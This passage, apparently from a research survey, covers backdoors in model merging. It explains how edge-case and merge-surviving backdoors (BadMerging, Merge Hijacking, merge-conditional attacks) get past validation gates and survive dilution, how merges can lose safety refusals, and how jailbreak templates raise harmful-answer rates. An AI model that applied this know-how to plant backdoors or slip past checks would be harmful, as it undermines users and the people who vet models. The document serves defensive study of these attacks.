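|---|---|---|
| Overfitting by selection | Too high | Lower |
| Leaked test questions | Too high | Lower |
| Backdoor with a rare trigger | About right | About the same |

Fresh questions correct the score in the first two cases, where the problem is a bad estimate of average accuracy. A backdoored model may be as accurate on ordinary inputs as its score indicates, in which case a second sample of ordinary inputs will confirm the score.

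*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in federated learning, which works much like Covenant-72B's training except that participants use their own private data. It examines "edge-case" backdoors, whose triggers are genuine inputs rare enough to be missing from the training and test data. In one example, an image classifier labelled one airline's planes as trucks. Unlike an artificial mark, such a trigger can come up by accident, so the backdoor can harm users without the attacker doing anything further.

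Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, if a network is vulnerable to adversarial examples, a backdoor exists too. The theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks whose weight matrices have norm at most 1. It assumes that at some layer, the network's internal responses to a given set of ordinary and rare inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. It also assumes that changing each rare input by less than ε would make the network give the attacker's chosen answer.

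It follows that some change to that layer's weights makes the network give the attacker's answers on the unaltered rare inputs, while its outputs on the listed ordinary inputs stay exactly the same. The size of the change is at most

ε × √*m* / ρ

where ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of internal responses, a number close to zero when the responses are nearly dependent. The more easily small alterations fool the network, the smaller the change to its weights needs to be.

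If the ordinary inputs on the list are a validation set, the gate's score does not change. But the theorem covers only a finite list, because linear independence requires a layer with at least as many units as there are inputs on both lists. It guarantees nothing about ordinary inputs that aren't on the list, so an attacker who hasn't seen the validation set couldn't be sure of leaving every output on it unchanged. Language models also have a more complicated structure than the networks in the theorem.

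Detection can be hard even for a tester who already knows the right answer for every input. Checking whether a ReLU network always gives that answer is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect no efficient method that works for every network. Particular networks may still be easy to check.

The other result assumes that inputs are spread evenly over an *n*-dimensional cube. Under that assumption, one can construct a network that is wrong only in a region whose share of the cube shrinks exponentially as *n* grows, so methods that follow the network's gradients will almost certainly miss it. For example, if each input consists of 100 numbers between 0 and 1, inputs whose numbers average more than 0.75 make up less than four millionths of the cube. The proof uses a specially constructed network, so it doesn't show that backdoors in trained networks are always this well hidden.

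Wang and colleagues ran experiments on five tasks in image recognition, handwriting, sentiment and next-word prediction. Attackers who made up only 0.5–1% of participants could plant edge-case backdoors. Those who could submit any weights got past every defence the researchers tried, while those who could change only their own training data generally failed against filters that reject unusual changes. But such filters also reject honest participants with unusual data. One filter never accepted a change from any participant who had pictures of one airline's planes, even if the participant had labelled them correctly.

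In all five tasks, the backdoor was weaker when honest participants also had some of the rare inputs with correct labels, although it was still fairly strong when they had half of those inputs. This suggests that a backdoor is easiest to plant on inputs that are scarce in honest data, and these are likely to be scarce in validation data too.

The models were small by current standards, and averaging models over many rounds of training differs from merging finished checkpoints once. The second premise requires only that a model can perform well on ordinary data and fail on inputs that the data lacks. Experimental studies of merging itself also report backdoored merged models that keep high accuracy on clean data.

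### What a better validation set can add

A private validation set helps prevent contamination, because model makers can't train on questions they have never seen. One participant in the Marcoroni discussion proposed that dataset makers keep part of each test unpublished, so that a gap between public and private scores would reveal contamination. Xu and colleagues point out that the winner's curse comes from sampling noise and so affects private benchmarks too. A private set also does little against backdoors, because the attacker doesn't need to know the questions. A trigger that occurs in one input per million has a 99.8% chance of being absent from 2,000 ordinary inputs, whether or not anyone has published them.

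Newly written questions are better than paraphrases for finding leaks. When researchers trained models on paraphrased test questions, Xiao and Cheng could not detect the contamination by comparing original and paraphrased questions, but they could detect it by comparing the originals with newly generated ones.

A more varied test set can help a great deal with rare inputs. Suppose a trigger occurs in one input per million overall but in one per hundred within some category, such as documents in a particular language. Then 300 inputs from that category give a 95% chance of including the trigger, while random sampling would need 3 million. This could work well against edge-case backdoors, whose triggers are natural kinds of input, but only if the tester thinks of the right category. Several parties can also add variety by testing a model on their own private data and voting on it. Neither approach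 helps much if the trigger is an arbitrary string that belongs to no category.

A gate that counts correct answers gives a dangerous response the same weight as an arithmetic slip. A tester can instead reject any model that produces even one dangerous response. If a model produces none, the 3/*n* bound applies. With enough ordinary test inputs, this limits how often users will encounter the behaviour by accident, but not how often an attacker can trigger it on purpose.

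To build an adversarial validation set, the tester searches for inputs that make the model misbehave instead of sampling at random. The 3/*n* calculation no longer applies, and a well-designed search may find in a few hundred attempts what random sampling would miss in millions. How well this works depends on whether the backdoor leaves signs that can guide the search. Cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, some backdoors leave none that any efficient test can detect.

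Checking every input is impossible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. Validation works for models without backdoors because they usually respond similarly to similar inputs, so good answers to a few thousand questions are evidence about millions of others like them. A backdoor is a deliberate exception to that pattern, so good answers to similar inputs without the trigger are little evidence that a model has no backdoor.

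## Whether a backdoor survives merging

A backdoored checkpoint that passes the gate does no damage if the merge destroys the backdoor. This is quite possible, because a merge usually includes only a fraction of each checkpoint's task vector, and the backdoor shrinks along with everything else in it. In experiments, some merged models lost a backdoor almost completely, and others kept it at nearly full strength. Most of the difference seems to depend on the merging coefficient and on whether the attacker designed the backdoor to survive a merge.

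### Dilution in a toy case

A classifier gives every possible answer a score and picks the highest. Suppose that on one triggered input, the right answer would lead the attacker's answer by 2 points if there were no backdoor. Suppose also that the backdoor, at full strength, shifts this lead by 10 points in the attacker's favour. If the shift is proportional to the merging coefficient λ, then

lead of the right answer = 2 − 10λ

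The merged model's answer changes at a coefficient of 0.2. At 0.3, the lead is 2 − 3 = −1, so the model gives the attacker's answer. At 0.1, the lead is 2 − 1 = 1, so the model answers correctly even though a tenth of the backdoor is still in its weights.

Coefficients in real merges fall on both sides of that threshold. With the same invented scores, the formula gives these leads:

| Merge | Coefficient of each checkpoint | Lead of the right answer |
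|---|---|---|
| Japanese mathematics model found by evolutionary search | about 0.67 | −4.7 |
| Task arithmetic with the common fixed value | 0.3 | −1.0 |
| Greedy soup of 5 CLIP checkpoints | 0.2 | 0 |
| Greedy soup of 14 checkpoints of a larger image model | 0.07 | 1.3 |
| Full round of Covenant-72B training | 0.05 | 1.5 |
| Average of all 72 CLIP checkpoints | 0.014 | 1.9 |

In the two CLIP rows, the five checkpoints that the greedy gate kept each had about 14 times as much influence as in the average of all 72. A strict gate therefore has the side effect of reducing dilution, because each checkpoint it rejects leaves a larger share for those it admits.

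An attack success rate is measured over many inputs, and the right answer's lead varies across them. If the leads are spread evenly between 0 and 4 points, a coefficient of 0.3 flips every answer with a lead below 3, which is 75% of them. A coefficient of 0.1 flips 25%. The success rate therefore falls gradually as the coefficient shrinks. The toy backdoor has no effect on inputs without the trigger, so clean accuracy is the same at every coefficient. Someone who tunes the coefficient by validation score would not see when it became large enough for the backdoor to work.

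### The backdoor vector

The part of a checkpoint that dilution has to shrink has a precise definition, which comes from Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*. Take two checkpoints fine-tuned from the same base on the same task, one with a backdoor and one without. The backdoor vector is the backdoored checkpoint's weights minus the clean one's. The backdoored checkpoint's task vector is then the clean task vector plus the backdoor vector, and the merge formula gives

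merge with the backdoored checkpoint = merge with its clean twin + λ × backdoor vector

This is exact for any method that adds task vectors with fixed coefficients, including simple averaging and task arithmetic. It fails for TIES, where which changes are kept from one checkpoint depends on the changes in the others.

Researchers can calculate a backdoor vector because they train both the backdoored checkpoint and a clean version of it. Someone who downloads a suspect checkpoint has no clean version to subtract. Even the researchers' vector probably contains more than the backdoor, since two training runs without a backdoor also end with slightly different weights.

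Pawlak and colleagues added backdoor vectors to clean image classifiers at increasing strength. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed flat while the attack success rate rose sharply, much as in the toy case. Subtracting a vector weakened the attack, and they propose a defence based on this.

### Where real networks depart from the toy case

The equation above describes a model's weights, but the model's behaviour need not change in proportion to them, because the input passes through many layers whose effects multiply.

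Suppose one layer detects the trigger, the next turns that detection into a wrong answer, and the base model does neither. At a coefficient of 0.3, the merged model has 0.3 of the detection and 0.3 of the response, so the backdoor keeps only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of its effect. It shifts the lead by 0.9 points, and the right answer still leads by 1.1. The linear formula would have predicted a shift of 3 points, enough for the backdoor to survive.

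Curved boundaries between classes also allow behavior that is impossible in the toy case. BadMerging (Zhang et al.) examined merged image classifiers and found that the internal representation of a triggered image moved gradually along a path as the coefficient changed. The region that a network assigns to a class has an irregular shape, so the path can leave it and come back. An image can therefore get the attacker's answer at coefficients of 0 and 1 but a different answer at 0.3.

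The toy case also treats the right answer's 2-point lead as fixed, but the lead depends partly on the other checkpoints in the merge. A checkpoint trained for the same task may widen it, while one trained for something else may barely change it or even narrow it.

*RogueMerge* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models add a difficulty for the attacker. They write one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so small disturbances from merging build up over an answer. If an attack needs an exact string of ten tokens and merging reduces the chance of getting each one right to 90%, the whole string appears only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

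Assuming that task vectors add up linearly is still useful for predicting the direction of an effect. Pawlak and colleagues acknowledge that their work relies on this assumption, which they say holds for large models with a lot of pre-training. They tested image classifiers and leave open whether their framework carries over to large language models.

### Evidence that merging removes backdoors

Merging might even be a way to clean a suspect model without retraining it. *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) proposes averaging the model with several others of the same architecture, because any one backdoor would then be in the minority and its influence would shrink. The person doing the merging doesn't need to know which model has the backdoor or what its trigger is.

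Their main experiment used BERT-base, a small language model, fine-tuned on a dataset called SST-2 to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They trained one benign model and five backdoored ones, each with a different published attack. They then averaged each backdoored model with the benign one, and finally averaged all six models together. These are the attack success rates, in per cent:

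| Attack | Before merging | Merged with the benign model | Six-model merge | Benign model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100.0 | 59.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| InsertSent | 100.0 | 34.7 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Syntactic | 95.7 | 38.5 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| LWS | 97.9 | 66.1 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
| BITE | 81.5 | 58.0 | 47.5 | 41.4 |

The last column shows the baseline, a model with no backdoor, which still gets some of the altered sentences wrong. For BadNet, the six-model merge is only about 4 points worse than this baseline, and for InsertSent the difference is negligible. The merge did worst against LWS, which stayed more than 10 points above the baseline.

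Clean accuracy was about 93% in all these merges, slightly higher than the 92.5% of the BadNet model alone.

The pattern fits the toy case fairly well. In a two-model average, the backdoored model has a coefficient of 0.5, and three of the five backdoors still worked more than half the time. In a six-model average, the coefficient is about 0.17, and most of the effect disappeared.

The benign model was almost unnecessary. When Arora and colleagues averaged only the five backdoored models, the BadNet attack succeeded 17.3% of the time. Each backdoor had a different trigger, so for any one trigger, the other four models were effectively clean.

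This is less reassuring if the backdoors are related. In experiments by Pawlak and colleagues, adding a second backdoor vector often made the first attack more successful. The effect was strong when the two attacks had the same task and target answer, and weaker when either differed. Merging several untrustworthy checkpoints is therefore a poor defence if they might have a common source.

The choice of partner matters even when the coefficient stays the same. In three separate merges, Arora and colleagues gave the BadNet model a coefficient of 0.5 and averaged it with a benign sentiment model trained on another collection of reviews. The success rate fell to 78.0% with the partner trained on Amazon reviews and to 84.8% with the one trained on Yelp reviews, but barely changed, at 99.5%, with the one trained on IMDB film reviews. The rate dropped to 13.1% only when all three partners were included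 in the same merge.

Merging also weakened the backdoor less when the backdoored model had trained for longer than its single benign partner, and in one such pair the success rate was still 67.3%. This is probably because longer training moves a model further from the base, which gives it a larger task vector. The difference in training length mattered less in bigger merges. The researchers tested 200 of the many six-model merges they made from models trained for different lengths of time, and found success rates close to the benign model's.

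They also tried partners whose training they knew little about, merging a backdoored model with each of the 28 possible pairs of eight public sentiment models from Hugging Face. This reduced the backdoor's success rate considerably. Suitable partners are easy to find for common tasks. *Cut the Deadwood Out* (2024) counts 262 BERT-base models on Hugging Face trained on SST-2 alone, but criticises the approach for offering no principled way to choose among them.

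How much of the backdoor remained also depended on the task. For sorting news articles by topic, the six-model merge reduced the average success rate of the five attacks from 91.0% to 2.8%, close to the benign model's 2.1%. For judging whether a sentence answers a question, the average success rate after merging was 26.5%, compared with 15.4% for the benign model.

Larger models gave similar results on the film reviews. After merging, the BadNet success rate was 7.0% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Mistral, both with 7 billion weights. Arora and colleagues also tested a language model from a public backdoor-detection competition. Its backdoor made it produce a harmful string of text. Averaging the model with a single benign one cut the success rate from 98.5% to 2.0%, a much larger drop than the same kind of merge produced for most of the classifiers. One would expect this if long, exact outputs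 are fragile.

A validation gate would have had a good chance of rejecting that model before any merge. It answered 45.3% of the questions correctly on a benchmark of easy science questions, compared with 57.0% for the benign model, and it also did worse on three other benchmarks.

These results are encouraging, but they come from attacks designed to compromise a single model, and an attacker who expects a merge can prepare for it.

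### Evidence that a backdoor can survive

Zhang and colleagues studied an attacker of this kind. The attacker supplies one checkpoint and knows the public base model, but not which other checkpoints will be merged, what method the user will choose or what the coefficients will be. The experiments used image classifiers built on CLIP, each fine-tuned for a different task.

Zhang and colleagues began with four older attacks, which succeeded at least 89% of the time before merging. After merging, none exceeded 30% with any of five merging methods. The simplest attack fell from 100% to 4.99% under task arithmetic. They attribute the drop to small coefficients and note that Arora and colleagues had also seen it with older attacks.

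The new attack, BadMerging, behaved very differently. Under task arithmetic with six tasks, it succeeded 98.14% of the time, and with the four other merging methods it stayed above 96%. The researchers also varied the number of tasks:

| Tasks merged | Accuracy of clean merge | Accuracy of backdoored merge | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.76% | 75.72% | 100% |
| 4 | 77.71% | 77.63% | 99.89% |
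| 6 | 76.51% | 76.39% | 98.14% |
| 8 | 76.34% | 76.29% | 92.52% |

The coefficient was 0.3 in every row, so scaling can't explain the decline in the last column. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to interference from the other checkpoints, whose changes to the same weights disturb the backdoor. Dilution involves both scaling and interference, and in this experiment interference alone was a weak defence.

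A backdoor can also affect tasks that the attacker's checkpoint was not built for. In one variant of the attack, the attacker supplied a general image classifier and targeted another contributor's task, such as reading road signs. When the checkpoints were merged with task arithmetic, the merged model classified road signs containing the trigger as "stop sign" 99.06% of the time. Across five target tasks and five merging methods, the success rate was never below 89%. Even if a user's road-sign checkpoint is trustworthy, another checkpoint in the merge can therefore make the merged model misread signs that contain the trigger.

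The attack's success rate was 8 to 10 percentage points lower on a larger version of CLIP with about three times as many weights, but at around 90% it was still a serious threat. Zhang and colleagues suspect that larger models are inherently more robust to triggered images.

BadMerging's trigger had some effect even when the attacker's checkpoint contained no backdoor, with a success rate of 18.2% under task arithmetic and 52.27% under TIES. Pawlak and colleagues likewise found that such triggers could work on merges made only of clean checkpoints, which they trace to weaknesses in the base model. To that extent the attack resembles an adversarial example, so refusing the suspect checkpoint would not stop it completely. Under task arithmetic, though, backdooring the checkpoint raised the success rate from 18.2% to 98.14%.

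### Ten checkpoints for the same task

All those merges combined checkpoints for different tasks, and the ones made by task arithmetic used a coefficient of 0.3. Averaging many checkpoints for one task is closer to a model soup and should dilute a backdoor more. Zhang and colleagues also tested this. The older attacks' success rates quickly fell to zero as the number of checkpoints grew, while BadMerging's declined but stayed above 90%.

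BadMerging succeeded much less often than in the original study when Pawlak and colleagues tested it in averages of one backdoored checkpoint and nine clean ones, each with a coefficient of 0.1. It succeeded 27% of the time on one image dataset and 84% on another, with large differences between repeated runs. A classic attack succeeded only 0.2–0.3% of the time. It isn't clear why BadMerging's results differed so much between the two studies, since both teams used CLIP models and simple averaging.

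Pawlak and colleagues also developed a stronger attack, which succeeded 97.21% and 99.99% of the time in the same ten-checkpoint merges. Clean accuracy stayed within about 0.05 points of a clean merge. A coefficient of 0.1 therefore protects against some backdoors, as the weaker attack's results on the first dataset suggest, but gives almost no protection against others.

### Survival in language models

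Two later studies report that backdoors can survive in merged language models with billions of weights. Both assume an attacker who supplies one checkpoint and doesn't know how the user will merge it.

The backdoor attack in *Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had a 100% success rate in a three-task merge of Llama-3-8B under task arithmetic, and at least 91.8% with three other merging methods. The rate stayed at 100% as the number of tasks rose from two to six. It was low when the attacker's checkpoint had a very small share of the merge, but already high at a share of 0.2.

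Zhang, He and colleagues then reported success rates of 99–100% with four merging methods, in merges that combined skills such as mathematics and answering medical questions. The attack remained effective as they varied the attacker's coefficient between 0.25 and 0.4, which they describe as the practical range. They consider a coefficient as small as 0.1 rare because each checkpoint would then contribute too little. That may be true of merges that combine different skills, but not of large soups of checkpoints trained for the same task.

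The same researchers tested Merge Hijacking in their own merges, and its success rate was 0%. Yuan and colleagues had themselves found that BadMerging, developed for image classifiers, did not work on their language models even before merging. These failures could partly reflect how much effort people put into tuning a rival's method. They also suggest that survival depends on the type of model and task, so a high success rate in one study is weak evidence about a different kind of merge.

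The older attacks are the best evidence of what happens to backdoors designed without merging in mind, and those backdoors mostly fade. The purpose-built attacks show only that an attacker can design a backdoor to survive. That is enough for the third premise, which doesn't require that backdoors usually survive.

### Whether a gate would have admitted these checkpoints

These studies measured accuracy and attack success, but none ran a validation gate and recorded its decisions, so the claim that a gate would admit the checkpoints is an inference. No published experiment appears to have included a backdoored checkpoint among the candidates for a greedy soup. The closest is the same-task test by Zhang and colleagues, who trained their checkpoints with the recipe from *Model soups* but averaged all of them rather than selecting them by score.

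The inference is strongest for gates that score each checkpoint separately. Yuan and colleagues say their attacker must get past pre-merge validation. Their figures imply that the backdoored checkpoint scored 80.8% on its own task before merging, the same as a clean one. Zhang, He and colleagues assume that users accept any checkpoint that meets a certain performance standard. In their tests, the attacker's checkpoint did slightly better than its clean counterpart on ordinary tasks, so a gate based on those tasks would not have favored the clean one.

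Other attacks would probably have failed such a gate. When Yuan and colleagues adapted BadMerging to language models, its checkpoint scored 54.6% on ordinary inputs. Another attack, originally for image models, produced a checkpoint that scored 6%, and its backdoor almost vanished in the merge. A more aggressive version survived merging 100% of the time, but its checkpoint scored 0%. That backdoor survived only because it had ruined the checkpoint, which any validation gate would detect. The newer attacks matter because they avoided this trade-off.

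A gate may instead score the finished merge. With BadMerging and six tasks, the backdoored merge scored 76.39% and the clean one 76.51%. This 0.12-point difference is about an eighth of the standard error for 2,000 test inputs at that accuracy. In the Llama-3-8B merge, the backdoored version scored 74.4% on the attacker's own task and the clean one 77.8%, with little or no difference on the other two tasks. Yuan and colleagues used 500 test examples per task, which gives a standard error of about 1.9 points, so even the 3.4-point difference would not be conclusive.

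These comparisons also differ from a greedy gate's because they use the backdoored checkpoint's clean twin, which no user has. A greedy gate compares the merge with and without the new checkpoint. If the clean twin would have raised the score comfortably, the backdoored version would probably pass too. But suppose the score to match is 80.60%, and the clean twin would have brought the merge to 80.65%. A backdoor that lowers the merge's accuracy by 0.12 points would bring it to 80.53%, and the gate would reject the checkpoint. In close cases, the gate could therefore reject some backdoored checkpoints for small losses of accuracy, but it would also reject many clean ones for equally small differences.

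Scoring checkpoints separately has a further weakness, since *From Purity to Peril* reports models that show no backdoor until someone merges them.

If a greedy gate admitted a backdoored checkpoint, the backdoor's success rate in the soup would depend on how many other checkpoints the gate admitted. Each checkpoint has a coefficient of 0.33 in a soup of three and 0.07 in a soup of fourteen. Both BadMerging and Merge Hijacking worked well at coefficients around 0.3. The closest evidence for large soups comes from the ten-checkpoint merges, where success ranged from almost zero to almost 100% depending on the attack.

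## Testing the parts and testing the merged model

The backdoors in the experiments above worked in one checkpoint before merging. Merging can also produce bad behaviour that none of the checkpoints showed on its own. A test measures how one set of weights responds to inputs. Merging creates a new set, so test results for the checkpoints can only help predict how the merged model will behave.

Most of the evidence is about refusals. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers check this by measuring the harmful-answer rate, the share of such requests that a model answers.

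### Why safe parts don't guarantee a safe merge

Suppose a toy model refuses harmful requests whenever the product of two weights is above 0.5. Checkpoint A has weights 1 and 1, and checkpoint B has −1 and −1. Both products are 1, so both checkpoints refuse. Averaging their weights gives 0 and 0, so the product is 0 and the merged model answers harmful requests.

A and B behave identically, so no test of their behaviour can tell them apart. Yet averaging A with a copy of itself gives a model that refuses, while averaging A with B gives one that doesn't. Merging can also strengthen refusals. Checkpoints with the weights (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) also each have a product of 1, but their average, (1.25, 1.25), has a product of about 1.56.

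Checkpoints from the same base rarely differ as much as A and B, but weights in real language models do interact. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes copying blocks of weights from safety-trained models into versions without that training. Adding more safety-trained blocks sometimes made a model refuse fewer malicious requests, and a well-chosen subset could work better than the full set.

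The effect of merging on ordinary skills is also hard to predict. *Command A* (2025) describes a language model that Cohere made partly by merging specialist models. It reports that giving a specialist more weight usually improved performance in that specialist's domain, but the resulting losses in other domains were "much less predictable", so Cohere tried many combinations of weights and measured the results.

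According to *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025), a study of image models, merging preserves knowledge the models share but interferes with knowledge only one of them has. If safety training works the same way, its effects should survive merging best when every checkpoint has had it.

### Merging honest checkpoints

*Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) showed early on that merging a poorly aligned model with well-aligned ones can make the result unsafe. The poorly aligned model's unsafe behavior isn't hidden, so a safety test of each part should usually find it. Later studies examined merges where the parts behave better, or at least no worse than one another.

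Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, merged safety-trained chat models with specialists in mathematics or code. These are harmful-answer rates on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, in per cent:

| Parts | Chat model alone | Specialist alone | Merged by task arithmetic | Merged by TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, chat and mathematics | 21.5 | 42.0 | 26.5 | 35.75 |
| Llama 3, chat and code | 21.5 | 61.25 | 38.0 | 45.0 |
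| Mistral, chat and mathematics | 54.75 | 46.0 | 55.75 | 62.0 |

The Llama 3 merges all fall between their parts, so testing both parts would have given a fair idea of what to expect. Both Mistral merges are worse than either part, negligibly for task arithmetic but by about 7 points for TIES. On a second set of harmful requests, the TIES merge reached 79.8%, compared with 53.1% and 69.6% for its parts. But another averaging method, Model Stock, brought the Llama 3 chat and code merge down to 17.25%, which is better than either part.

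A merge can also keep one kind of safety training and lose another. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned one copy of a small language model to refuse harmful requests and another to classify medical requests by how harmful they were. When they merged the two with equal weights, the resulting model still refused 81–85% of adversarial requests, close to the refusal specialist's 88.0%. Classification accuracy fell from 77.0% to at most 12.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four levels. Someone who tested only refusals would have thought the model's safety training was mostly intact.

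The two task vectors were almost orthogonal, which is supposed to make merging easy. But the refusal vector was four to five times larger than the other in each layer, partly because the refusal copy had far more training data. Even when both copies had the same amount of data, classification accuracy was no higher than 10.5% with three of the four merging methods. The fourth, which combined DARE and TIES, raised it to 20.0%, but refusals fell to 29.2%. This was a case study of one model with a billion weights, so larger models may behave differently.

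Two other studies merged a model with an earlier version of itself and got opposite results. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes merging chat models back towards their base models. Safety scores on a test of toxic text fell as the base model's share grew, then settled near the base model's level. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025), merging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning on a new task reduced the safety loss caused by the fine-tuning. The results probably differ because the earlier version was less safe in the first study and safer in the second.

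The first of these papers argues that a merge between a base model and its chat version is always at least as safe as the base, and so adds no new risk, since the base is already public. Its results are consistent with this, but the experiments with copied blocks suggest that the arithmetic of merging does not guarantee it. The comparison with the base also doesn't help someone who replaces a chat model with a merge and expects the merge to refuse as reliably as the chat model did.

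How much an honest merge weakens refusals also depends on the model that receives the new skill. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) added a mathematics skill to three chat models, using four merging methods and five coefficients. Before merging, Qwen 2.5 answered 20% of harmful requests and Llama 3.1 answered 17%. These rates fell slightly after merging, mostly because of how the scoring treated requests for copyrighted text. Mistral's rate rose from 48% to between 51% and 65%. The choice of merging method made little difference.

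But a strongly aligned model is not always safe from this. When the same researchers merged Qwen 2.5 with a checkpoint fine-tuned on general instructions, its harmful-answer rate rose from 20% to 28%, although that training was not meant to weaken refusals.

### Behaviour that appears only after merging

If merging can change behaviour by accident, an attacker may be able to cause such a change deliberately. *From Purity to Peril* reports experiments on image models and two kinds of language model, using 12 datasets. The attack success rate of every part was no better than random guessing before merging, but the merged model's rate could reach nearly 100%. Of the detectors the researchers tried, even those given the most information found nothing wrong with the parts.

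That attack requires control over all the checkpoints in the merge, but *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Unalignment Against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of delayed backdoor with a single malicious contributor, who doesn't know which honest checkpoints or merging method the user will choose. The change is not always so well hidden before the merge. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026), the altered checkpoints were visibly less safe than the originals for two of three model families. Harmful-answer rates rose from 3.1% and 8.1% to 26.3% and 29.0% for Llama 2, and from 1.0% to 23.3% for one of the two Llama 3 checkpoints. Careful testing could have detected these increases.

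In both of the 2026 studies, merges of unaltered checkpoints stayed about as safe as their parts. Merging alone therefore doesn't explain the results.

### What each check can catch

The table compares checks at the two stages, on the assumption that each check includes both ordinary questions and harmful requests and that the tester doesn't know any trigger.

| Problem | Check before merging | Check after merging | Both checks |
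|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary defect in one checkpoint | Usually finds it and shows which checkpoint is at fault | Finds it if enough of it survives dilution | Find it, and also find defects that merging creates |
| Backdoor already active in one checkpoint | Finds it only by luck, or if the backdoor lowers the score | The same | Give two chances, both poor |
| Bad behaviour that appears after merging and needs no trigger | Misses it, unless the alteration has side effects | Finds it | Find it |
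| Bad behaviour that appears after merging and needs a trigger | Misses it, unless the alteration has side effects | Finds it only by luck, or if refusals also weaken without the trigger | Little better than the check after merging |

The third row shows the clearest advantage of testing the merged model. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, the merged models answered 71.9–85.4% of harmful requests without any trigger. Even at 71.9%, the chance that a model refuses five in a row is about 0.2%, assuming the requests are independent. Five harmful requests would therefore almost always expose a model that might pass a test of a thousand mathematics questions.

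Side effects can still reveal such checkpoints before the merge. The altered Mistral checkpoints in that study had harmful-answer rates close to the originals', so they would probably have passed a safety test. But their scores on MMLU, the knowledge test, fell from 64.1% to 48.1% and 49.7%. Comparing them with other Mistral checkpoints on general knowledge would have given good reason to reject them at the gate.

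In the fourth row, even knowing the trigger doesn't help a tester find the backdoor before the merge. The altered checkpoints that Chen and colleagues tested refused all harmful requests, with or without the trigger. After merging, the models answered 86–96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Without the trigger, the Llama 3.1 merges answered 8–18%, compared with 2.5% for clean merges, and an ordinary safety test might have picked up that difference. The Qwen 3.5 merges answered none without the trigger, the same as the clean merges.

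Chen and colleagues also tried a detector that looks for suspicious inputs. They measured how often it would rank a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one, where guessing would score 50%. The detector scored 50–57% on the altered checkpoints and 94–100% on the merged models, where the backdoor was detectable because it had become active. However, the researchers supplied the triggered inputs themselves. The result suggests that such a detector could flag an attack while the model is in use, but not that it would let a tester who doesn't know the trigger find the backdoor beforehand, since the tester would first have to search for the trigger.

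Testing checkpoints before merging is still worthwhile because most faults aren't hidden. Ma, Shi and colleagues merged Qwen 2.5 with a checkpoint whose maker had trained it not to refuse. The merged model's harmful-answer rate was 47%, compared with 20% for Qwen alone and 63% for the checkpoint alone, so testing the checkpoint first would have given ample warning. Another checkpoint, whose maker had also tried to remove refusals, had a rate of only 21% on its own and did not make the merged model less safe.

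Testing the parts also takes less work when people reuse them. A pool of 12 checkpoints needs 12 individual tests, but there are 4,083 ways to merge two or more of them, even without varying the coefficients. Whoever releases a merge has to test only that merge, but the result doesn't carry over to a merge with different checkpoints or coefficients.

If the merged model fails, the tester can look for the cause by rebuilding the merge without each checkpoint in turn and seeing when the problem goes away. This may not work with two checkpoints, since removing either one undoes the merge and could make a delayed backdoor disappear. The test is more informative with three, because the single-contributor attack worked with either one or two honest partners. Removing one of two honest partners would therefore leave the problem in place, while removing the malicious checkpoint would eliminate it.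 If all the checkpoints come from one attacker, several of them may be responsible.

### Moving the gate

Greedy soups and evolutionary search already test merged models, but usually only for accuracy. In the experiments by Ma, Liu and colleagues, the TIES merge of the two Mistral models answered 59.2% of school mathematics questions correctly, compared with 50.2% for the chat model alone. A gate meant to improve the chat model's mathematics would have accepted this merge, even though the merged model answered more harmful requests than either original model.

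Adding harmful requests to a validation gate that runs after the merge addresses this. The gate can then catch accidental losses of safety training as well as planted behaviour that needs no trigger. It covers only the kinds of safety that someone thinks to test, as the lost ability to classify medical requests shows.

The gate also has to test more than one wording of each harmful request. Ma, Shi and colleagues gave merged models harmful requests in fixed wording, then tried six publicly known templates for getting round refusals, counting a request as answered if any template worked. A merge based on Gemma 2 answered 2% of the fixed requests, the lowest rate among the six model families and sizes tested, but 60% with the templates. A merge based on Phi-4-mini answered 14% in both tests. The unmerged Gemma model answered 64% with the templates, so merging did not cause the weakness. Comparing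 the merged model with its base would therefore have shown no loss of safety, even though the merged model was easy to manipulate.

Testing the merged model instead of its parts does little to catch behaviour that needs a trigger, because a few thousand test inputs are as unlikely to include a rare trigger after the merge as before it. A passing result also applies only to the weights tested. If someone else uses the merged model as a part in a new merge, behaviour that was absent when the first model was tested could appear in the new one.

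## Looking for hidden behaviour before accepting a checkpoint

A few thousand ordinary test questions will almost never include a rare trigger, so finding a backdoor takes other methods. Researchers have tried searching for inputs that make a model misbehave, reconstructing the trigger, examining the model's weights or internal activity, and having several parties test the model on their own private data.

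A yes-or-no check for backdoors has a detection rate, which is the share of backdoored models it flags, and a false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean models it flags. A check that flags every model has a perfect detection rate, so neither rate is very informative without the other.

### Searching for bad behaviour

The simplest search is to try many prompts, which requires only the ability to query the model. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a blog post, describes a public puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street, which planted backdoors in three copies of the 671-billion-weight model DeepSeek-V3. The post's author and a friend began by automatically sending the models diverse prompts, which the post lists among the approaches that "didn't quite work".

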